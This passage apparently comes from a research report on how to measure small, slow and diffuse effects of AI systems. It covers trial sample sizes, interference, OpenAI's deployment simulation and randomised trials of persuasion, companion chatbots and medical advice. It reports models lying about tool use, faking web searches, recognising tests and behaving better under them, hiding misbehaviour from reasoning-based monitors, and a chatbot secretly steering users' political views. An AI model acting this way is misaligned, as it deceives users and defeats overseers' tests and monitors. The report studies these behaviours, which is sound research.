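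Most of the difficulty comes from the cases that would have happened anyway. If the system caused a problem that nobody otherwise had, at the same rate of 1 in 1,000 users, testers would need only about 3,000 users for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a case. Detecting an equally frequent harm on top of the background rate takes 500 times as many people.

If a trial with 1,000 people per group found the same rate of the problem in both groups, its margin of error would still be about 1.9 percentage points. That result would be compatible with nearly 2 million extra cases among 100 million users.

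Medical researchers sometimes run what the FDA calls a large simple safety study, in which they follow many people and record only a few outcomes. Companies mostly run these after approval. A big AI company could probably randomise 1.5 million users more easily than any drug maker could, but it would also have to find out who became depressed, which it may not be able to tell from its logs. Half of those users, 750,000 people, would get the new system, which is already a release and too large to be a small first stage. In this example the trial would cause about 750 extra cases, far fewer than 100,000.

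### Effects that come late

Lewis and Rao measure the size of an experiment in person-weeks, which makes sense for an ad that works within two weeks or not at all. For slow effects, the length of the trial also matters. Following 52,000 people for one week gives the same number of person-weeks as following 1,000 people for a year, but only the longer trial could detect an effect that takes six months to appear.

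A trial measures the effect that exists when it ends. If an effect takes six months to appear, the true difference between the groups at three months is zero. Adding participants makes researchers more certain of that zero, but gives them no information about what happens later.

The same problem arises when people's use of a product changes. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by experimenters at universities and technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the example of a two-week trial of a coding agent. If users spend those weeks on routine debugging and later use the agent to move whole code bases to new systems, no amount of data from the trial can show how the later work will go.

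Many slow effects build up gradually, so a shorter trial can partly make up for its length by including far more people. Suppose an effect will reach d = 0.3 after a year but only a tenth of that after five weeks. A year-long trial needs 174 people per group to detect it, while a five-week trial needs 17,400. Even then, the researchers would have found an effect of d = 0.03 and would not know that it was going to grow.

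Drug regulators compromise on side effects that take time to appear. According to the European Medicines Agency, most side effects first appear within a few months, so 300 to 600 patients are usually enough for six months of treatment and 100 for a full year. By the rule of three, finding no cases of a side effect in 100 patients rules out only rates above 3 per cent. The standard is therefore much looser for late harms than for early ones, unless animal studies or similar drugs give reason to expect late harms. In 2024 slides from SBIA, an FDA programme that advises companies, the agency also recommends following all randomised patients until the trial ends, especially for slow risks. Otherwise the results leave out people who quit, perhaps because they felt worse.

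Frequent updates to AI models make late effects even harder to study. Suppose an effect takes 12 months to appear and a company replaces its model every four months. Ordinary users will have used three models in a row by the end of the year, so any effect on them over that time comes from all three.

Researchers can keep participants on the original version despite updates, a practice that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "pinning". This gives a clean comparison, but of a version that nobody else uses any more. They can instead allow the updates and study the effect of access to the company's chatbot, whatever model is behind it. This is closer to real life, but it can't show which model caused a change, and the result predicts next year's effects only if next year's models affect people in much the same way.

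Another option is to predict the late effect from early signs. Chou and colleagues describe the "surrogate index", which uses existing data to relate short-term measures to a long-term outcome, then applies that relationship to an experiment's short-term results. This could save years, but it assumes the relationship holds for the new product, and doctors wrongly made that assumption about extra heartbeats and sudden death. Somebody must also have followed people for the full period at least once to establish the relationship.

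### When one person's use affects another

All the calculations so far assume that one person's use does not affect anyone else. Statisticians call it interference when it does. Write Y(a, p) for a person's average outcome, where a is 1 if that person uses the system and 0 if not, and p is the share of all people who use it. A trial that gives the system to a share p of people estimates the trial contrast:

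Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)

Anyone deciding whether to make the system available to everybody needs the effect at full use:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

*Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) lists "global average treatment effect" and "total treatment effect" among the names for this second quantity. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) identifies it as the relevant quantity for deciding whether to treat everybody. Without interference, p makes no difference and the two quantities are equal.

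The effect measured in a trial can differ greatly from the effect when everyone uses the tool, as an invented case shows. A hundred equally good applicants compete for 10 jobs, so each has a 10 per cent chance. Researchers give five of them a writing tool that raises their chance to 20 per cent. Those five can expect to take one job, which leaves nine for the other 95, or about 9.5 per cent each. The researchers therefore measure a benefit of 10.5 percentage points. If everyone then gets the tool, there are still 100 applicants for 10 jobs, so each again has a 10 per cent chance and the benefit is zero.

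The table fills in the steps between, assuming that the tool keeps the same relative advantage as it spreads.

| Applicants with the tool | Chance for a user | Chance for a non-user | What a trial would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | – |
| 5 | 20% | 9.5% | 10.5 points |
| 50 | 13.6% | 6.4% | 7 points |
| 95 | 10.3% | 4.9% | 5 points |
| 100 | 10% | – | – |

At every stage, each applicant is right to want the tool, because applicants without it do worse and worse. But the tool never creates a job, so a researcher who multiplied the trial result by 100 applicants would wrongly predict about 10 extra jobs.

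Repeating the trial in a thousand towns would only make the estimate of 10.5 more precise. *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (2025) shows that when people compete for scarce places, the usual estimate does not recover the effect at full use, even if researchers assign the treatment at random. *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?* (2026) describes a standard type of estimator that ignores market-wide effects and stays biased even as the market grows.

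Interference can also hide an effect. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a computer's risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. Judges like to be consistent, so one who sees the score only half the time may ignore it. In one of Raji and Liu's proposed models, a judge starts following the score only when it appears in more than a certain share of cases. If that share were 60 per cent, a trial that showed the score in half the cases would find no effect, but the judge would begin to follow the score if the court then adopted it for every case.

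### Varying the share of users between places

Researchers can measure interference by randomising twice. They first randomly choose what share of people to treat in each town or school, and then randomly choose which people to treat. If untreated people in towns where many are treated do worse than people in towns where nobody is, the treatment is harming people who never received it. The effect at full use is the difference in outcomes between towns where everyone is treated and towns where nobody is.

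Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study help with job hunting for educated young people in France. They randomly set the share of eligible job seekers offered help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. The trial ran from 2007 to 2010 and involved nearly 30,000 people, according to the research network J-PAL. People who were offered help were more likely to find stable work, which would have looked like a success in an ordinary trial, but their gains came partly at the expense of those who were not offered help, and the programme had very little net benefit.

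These designs need more people because people in the same place tend to resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. Suppose the correlation between pupils in the same school is 0.05, and researchers compare whole schools of 100 pupils. They need about six times as many pupils (1 + 99 × 0.05) as a trial that assigns pupils individually. To detect d = 0.3 they would need 10 or 11 schools per group, which is manageable, but for d = 0.03 they would need more than 1,000. Larger schools would not help much, because at this correlation a school of any size provides at most as much information as 20 independently sampled pupils.

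*Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) shows that varying the share of users lets researchers see how effects change with that share, but also makes their estimate of the average effect less precise. A World Bank blog post on the same work warns that splitting people into equal thirds isn't necessarily right, even though it looks natural. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (Cai and Pouget-Abadie, 2022) finds that simpler designs are best only when there is no interference, so researchers have to guess how people interact before they can choose a good design.

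The share also has to be calculated out of everyone who interacts, including people outside the study. Baird and colleagues mention a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered treatment to 80 per cent of the sample, which was only 20 per cent of all households. Likewise, if a fifth of a school's pupils enrol in a trial and all of them get a chatbot, the trial tests 20 per cent use.

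The hardest requirement to meet when testing AI is that effects must stay within each place. This is plausible for pupils who help each other with homework, but much less so for applicants to remote jobs or readers of the same websites. If a system affects the whole internet, there is no unaffected place left for comparison. A single market can be enough when a central authority allocates applicants by known rules, as in some school admissions. *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* shows that researchers can then record how people's applications change with treatment, recalculate the admission cut-offs and estimate the effect at full use. The method doesn't extend to employers reading application letters, because they don't follow such rules.

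### Getting more from each participant

Researchers need considerably fewer people if they also measure them before the trial starts. If scores at the start and end have a correlation of r, adjusting for the starting score multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, the 17,400 people per group needed for d = 0.03 become about 8,900. Lewis and Rao adjusted for past sales in this way, but the typical estimate of an advertiser's return still had a confidence interval more than 100 percentage points wide, because past purchases predicted later ones too poorly.

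Measuring each person several times also helps, because it averages out good and bad days. Having each person try both conditions in turn helps even more. With the same correlation of 0.7, Lehr's version of the formula for such crossover trials gives about 5,200 people in total for d = 0.03, instead of 35,000. But a crossover works only if the effect wears off when people stop using the system. It would suit a study of whether a chatbot improves someone's mood that evening, but not one of whether pupils forget how to write essays.

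Raising the dose is the fastest way to reduce the number of people a test needs. If the effect is proportional to the dose, doubling the dose cuts the required sample to a quarter. The FDA regards data from doses higher than the one a company plans to sell as highly informative about safety. Researchers could ask people to use a chatbot for an hour a day instead of ten minutes, which might raise the effect size d from 0.03 to 0.18 and reduce the required sample to about 480 people per group. If the harm depends on total hours of use, it would also appear sooner. But ten minutes a day may have no effect, or even a good one, and then results from heavy use would mislead researchers about ordinary users. Giving a few people a heavier dose also doesn't show what happens when everyone uses the system.

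Finally, researchers can pool trials. Ten trials with 1,750 people per group contain as many people as one trial large enough to detect d = 0.03. Pooling them works as well as running that one trial only if they all measure the same effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that studies of AI are hard to combine because they use different definitions and outcome measures. Different models may also have different effects. If the true effect varied between trials with a standard deviation of 0.05, reliably detecting an average effect of 0.03 would take at least 22 trials, however many people each enrolled.

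## Tests run before any member of the public uses the system

A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a system before the public can use it. Sample size is less of an obstacle than in a trial, because a company can have a new model write hundreds of thousands of replies without recruiting anybody. Choosing the prompts is the difficult part. Testers who choose unusual prompts can run a very large test and still not know how the model will behave in ordinary use.

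### Benchmarks, expert probing and red-teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions with known answers. It shows which of two models does those tasks better. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish an AI system's immediate output from the longer-term consequences of people using it, and argue that benchmarks measure only the output. A benchmark can show that a medical answer is correct, but not whether a patient would understand it or act on it.

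Expert probing measures what a model can do when skilled people use it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes cybersecurity tests in which the two stronger versions found software flaws and pieces of attacks but could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by themselves. Probing cannot show how often people will ask for such an attack, because that depends on the users.

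Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to Prussian war games and argues that AI companies have narrowed it to finding flaws in the model, overlooking problems that arise between models, users and their surroundings. One successful attack shows that a failure is possible. But red-teamers keep changing their prompts until one causes a failure, so their success rate depends on their skill and persistence as well as on the model. Schwartz and colleagues recommend using red-teaming to find failures and field tests to learn how common they are in regular use.

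Small changes to a test can also change the rate a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated hacking exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute looked for malicious actions against targets outside the exercise. The model took such actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. The rate in real use would depend on how users word their instructions.

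Testing a model on hard prompts can mislead testers about which failures will be common in ordinary use, even when the prompts come from real conversations. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared results on these prompts with results in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9 per cent of the prompts about graphic violence and 5.7 per cent of those about hate. In ordinary use, hateful replies were nearly three times as common as violent ones, at 39 and 14 per 100,000. The model failed on 0.0 per cent of the prompts about non-violent crime, yet about 11 in 100,000 of its replies to real users broke the rule on such crime.

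### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, developed a method called deployment simulation, which uses a random sample of what users recently wrote. It has six steps:

1. Researchers sample user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
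2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet put on the list.
4. The researchers add anything important to the list, then freeze the graders. Each grader is a set of instructions that tells another AI model how to recognise one behaviour.
5. The share of replies that a grader marks becomes the forecast for that behaviour.
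6. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results.

For example, if a grader marks 20 of 200,000 regenerated replies as harassment, the forecast is about 10 per 100,000 replies. Freezing the graders matters because a stricter grader could otherwise make the released model look worse than its forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4, the newest. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine mostly covered forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tool use. The rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use, because the researchers left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and people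 who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered three hypotheses in advance. The first two were that the simulation would forecast rates better than assuming no change, and better than the challenging prompts would. The third was that no new type of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered their main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the main forecasts only as pre-registered, which could easily mislead a reader about when they were made. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also corrected two errors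 in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. Both had made the simulation look better than it was.

### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues tested this across three changes of model, in the nine categories that the challenging prompts also covered. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92 per cent of cases (12 of 13), compared with 54 per cent (7 of 13) for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0 per cent on those prompts, so they could not predict a change in either direction.

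But a company cannot know before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times, a much smaller improvement.

The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and model. A high correlation is to be expected, because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others and any sensible forecast would reflect that. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, compared with about 0.87 for the previous model's rates. The typical error is more informative. OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15.

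The simulation forecast better than an assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not on average (p = 0.66). The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases, which gives most weight to common behaviours. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The test covered only 20 categories and one release, so the simulation may have an overall advantage that the test was too small to detect.

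| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

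The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, and OpenAI would have known from it to expect a threefold rise. But the forecast for false facts was so poor that it offset this success in the overall score.

The simulation beat the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with p = 0.047 for the average difference. The team corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat this result as confirming the second hypothesis.

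The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as predicted. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later showed that an audit of simulated replies would have found it before that model's release. The method can therefore detect a behaviour but still badly underestimate how common it will be.

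For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour, which fits the third hypothesis. But the threshold of 3 in 100,000 depends on the assumption that the audit detects any type that appears at least ten times in the sample. The team had only one real example, calculator hacking, for testing that assumption.

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so it is still unsuited to rare harms. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, but this helps only if someone can identify those conversations.

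### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation is unrealistic or because users start writing different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from GPT-5.2's time and to conversations from its own. The second simulation uses the right model and the right conversations, so any remaining difference from the real rates must come from the simulation method. Differences between the two simulations show the effect of using old conversations.

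The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, which they say they have since fixed. The next time OpenAI reported using the method in detail, it checked the simulation by regenerating GPT-5.5's replies to its own users and found a median error of a factor of 1.2.

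That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the three model changes in the study were fairly modest. A model with new abilities might attract requests that appear nowhere in the old conversations. The median variation in rates was also larger within one model's period of use than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted its models' instructions during those weeks.

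OpenAI has used the method for later releases, but improving it has made the forecasts harder to check. The company published estimates for GPT-5.5 before its release, then changed the simulation so much that it judged it could not fairly compare them with the actual rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI forecast a 40 per cent rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and decided that this did not materially change the risk.

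Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they edit files, run code and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate each tool's responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge model comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The same approach lets a company test a model before its staff start using it.

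### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier sessions and asked it to sort tests from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of sessions from traditional tests as tests, against 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests to save the answer in a file called "solution.py" revealed many of the tests. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. According to OpenAI, the model classified 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, a rate no higher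 than for real ones.

These figures show that a model can recognise a test when asked, but it may not consider the question while it works. GPT-5.2 explicitly considered in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from such tests, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. A model may also recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that awareness in a model's written reasoning had limited effect on its behaviour. However, Williams and colleagues used an AI monitor to judge whether such thoughts had affected the model's decisions, and it found an influence more often in the alignment tests than in simulated conversations. How much evaluation awareness distorts results probably varies between models and tests.

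OpenAI simulated sessions by having GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. Astra also had fewer sessions flagged for serious misbehaviour, with 34 against Sol's 73. It still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags after OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had expressed suspicion, so expressed suspicion does not explain the improvement.

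Astra may have suspected it was being tested without saying so, which could have affected the results. OpenAI also found that Astra reveals less about its misbehaviour in its written reasoning than earlier models did, and the monitor that flagged the sessions relied on that reasoning. Apollo Research, which had three days to test Astra, saw evaluation awareness in 41 to 51 per cent of its samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

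### Tests by outsiders

Only the developer has the private conversations that make these forecasts accurate. To see how well an outsider could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The people in it had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models.

The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions from the public data correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either, and withholding it from the graders raised the average error on dishonesty and similar behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An independent tester could therefore tell roughly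 which failures are common, but would often be wrong about whether a new model was better or worse. Predictions for other companies' models might be even less accurate, because the WildChat conversations all took place on ChatGPT.

### From replies to effects on people

Deployment simulation predicts single replies, which is its most important limit for studying diffuse effects. Real people wrote the messages in response to an older model, so the simulation can't show how they would react to the new one. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and did not find that it meaningfully improved their forecasts. But they were forecasting how often the model would misbehave, not whether months of conversation make someone lonelier or less willing to hear other views.

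The category closest to that question is emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage harmful dependency or exclusivity. The simulation predicted that such replies would become slightly less common with GPT-5.4, but they became about two and a half times as common. Even a perfect forecast of these replies would not have measured how many people became dependent. The flattering chatbot described earlier would probably pass this test.

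Simulation could still detect very small changes in what users receive. OpenAI notes that the technique could measure any property of a model's replies, so a company could use it to measure how often a new model agrees with the user. With 200,000 replies from each model, the company could probably detect a difference of about 0.009 standard deviations, based on the sample-size formula given earlier, which is too small for any user to notice. The company would still need studies with people to learn how such a change affects them.

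The simulation also would not reveal effects that arise between people. It could show that a new model writes better application letters, but not whether employers would stop trusting letters as a result, because it contains no employers.

### Simulated users and populations

Developers can test how a system responds to users' reactions without exposing real people by having another AI model play the user. OpenAI does this in tests of mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, using conversations that run for many turns and change with the tested model's replies. Such tests can expose failures that appear only in long conversations. But OpenAI makes the simulated users difficult on purpose, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also scores the model's messages, not any change in the user.

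Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, propose simulating the people as well. Their testbed would give each consenting employee of a company a computer replica, or "dynamic employee agent". A language model would receive the employee's role and background, then their answers to standard questionnaires on topics such as trust in the team. Calendar entries and other work data could supply the events of each day. The replicas would interact with simulated colleagues, and their moods, attitudes and habits would change from one simulated workday to the next.

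A company choosing between three ways to introduce an AI tool could try all three on the same simulated workforce. With real employees, it could try only one on each person and would wait months for the result. Vaid and Whillans recommend the testbed for AI in particular because AI's effects are spread across people and over time. In principle, the testbed could also estimate the effect of full use by comparing a simulation in which every employee has the tool with one in which nobody does.

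All this depends on the replicas responding as real employees would. Vaid and Whillans mention their experience of "empirically validating" such a platform but present no results from it. They say validation should check that the replicas match real employees in their average levels of states such as engagement, and in how much those states vary within a person, how they vary together and how gradually they change. It should also check that the replicas reproduce the known effects of past policy changes.

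Reproducing past effects is the more demanding test, because a replica could imitate an ordinary week well and still respond wrongly to a new tool. Replicas might also reproduce a past effect only because the language model's training data described it. Employees who agree to take part may trust management more than those who refuse, so their replicas could misrepresent the workforce. Vaid and Whillans also warn that language models imitate people outside Western industrialised countries less accurately.

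The testbed is meant to precede real pilots, not replace them, and it could be useful for discarding bad plans even if its predictions were only roughly right. Its predictions of slow effects would be the hardest to check. Researchers can compare replicas with the employees who went through an old reorganisation, but they have no such record of the long-term effects of a new kind of AI tool until people have used it for years.

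## Randomised trials with people

Simulations can predict what a chatbot will write, but researchers need real people to find out how it affects them. Several recent randomised trials come fairly close to measuring the small, slow effects that ordinary tests miss.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's opinions without their noticing. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After about four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

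For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It was told to raise the subject briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, each person in one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

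The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about payments of $1,500 a month, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero because its confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069. It passed the preregistered one-sided 5 per cent test, but it would fail the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims.

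The trial was still unusually sensitive. By the formula given earlier, researchers would need about 13,600 people per group to detect an effect this small reliably. Velez and colleagues came close to that sensitivity with about a tenth as many people, because they adjusted for six earlier measurements of each person's opinion.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument. When they replayed the opening messages of participants' earlier conversations, the chatbot raised basic income in about a quarter of the replays. But after five weeks of the real trial, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40 per cent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and the chatbot raised it in only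 about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. The replays may have misled the team because participants' earlier conversations included paid tasks, such as researching economic data.

### Chance of exposure and effect when exposed

Suppose that a share q of the people in a treated group meet a persuasive message, and that it moves each of them by an average of e. If the rest are unaffected, the average over the whole group is q × e + (1 − q) × 0. In words:

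effect in use = chance of exposure × effect when exposed

In this trial, the covert instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 among those who heard it.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. If the covert arguments had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the effect in use would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18, five times what the researchers found. The covert arguments were much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, against 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

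Timing probably made the gap look larger too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, whereas many people in the covert group had last heard the argument days or weeks before. In a side experiment during the first four weeks, a chatbot's favourable account of social media moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks after the trial but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. So the trial cannot show how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

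The formula is useful because different methods can measure its two parts. A company could replay past conversations to estimate how often users would get a certain kind of reply, then run a short trial to learn how such a reply affects people. Multiplying the results gives a reliable estimate only if the people in the trial resemble those who would get the reply in practice. People who bring up politics with a chatbot are likely to be politically engaged and hard to persuade, so a trial on the general public could overstate the effect on them. For companionship, such a trial might understate the effect, if lonely people are both more likely to seek it from a chatbot and more easily affected.

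The chance of exposure can also change after release. If more people start asking chatbots how to vote, a persuasion test from 2026 will understate the effect in 2028. A real effect of 1 percentage point could decide a close election.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that behave like friends. They adjusted the internal signals of one model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent finished. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation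 and answered questions a month later.

In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. The friendly versions also lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the study found no difference between the friendly and cold versions, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This result is precise by the standards of the field, but it does not rule out a harm of 0.03 standard deviations, the size used in the earlier example about loneliness.

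Participants grew more attached to the chatbot even as its appeal faded. People with friendly versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people with cold versions, and the difference widened over the weeks. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect on this a month later. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They inferred this pattern from four weeks of ratings, which falls far short of a diagnosis of addiction. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the end of the study may have caused some of it.

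Both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison cannot show whether a friendly chatbot is better or worse for people than no chatbot. People who discussed their feelings for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. But compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group improved and the feelings group stayed about the same. That looks more like a missed benefit than a harm, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-month or one-conversation study.

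Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most of these outcomes. *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial that measured different outcomes, found more of an effect. Its 992 participants asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days, and those with personalised versions came to differ from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information.

### Replika and the OpenAI trial

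Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a group without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. However, only 155 people finished. By the earlier formula, a trial of that size would probably miss any effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so the results are reassuring mainly about large effects.

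Within the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. This is a correlation, because the researchers could not randomise how human Replika seemed to each person. People who attributed a mind to the word games also reported larger effects on their social lives, though the link was weaker. Part of the pattern may arise because some people give higher ratings on every questionnaire.

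*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) mentioned earlier. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse.

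Everyone in this trial had a chatbot, so changes over time are hard to interpret. People who started out very lonely were less lonely at the end, but Fang and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, because people who join a study at an unusually bad moment tend to improve whatever they do. A trial could separate this from an effect of the chatbot by randomising the amount of use. If researchers are reluctant to assign people three hours a day of something they suspect is harmful, they could ask a random half of a group of heavy users to cut down.

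### Medical advice

A model can also do well on its own but fail to help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of illnesses and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some people to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told the rest to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the second group used a search engine or a trusted website.

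When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, which was worse than the group without the models. They were also no better than that group at choosing the right care.

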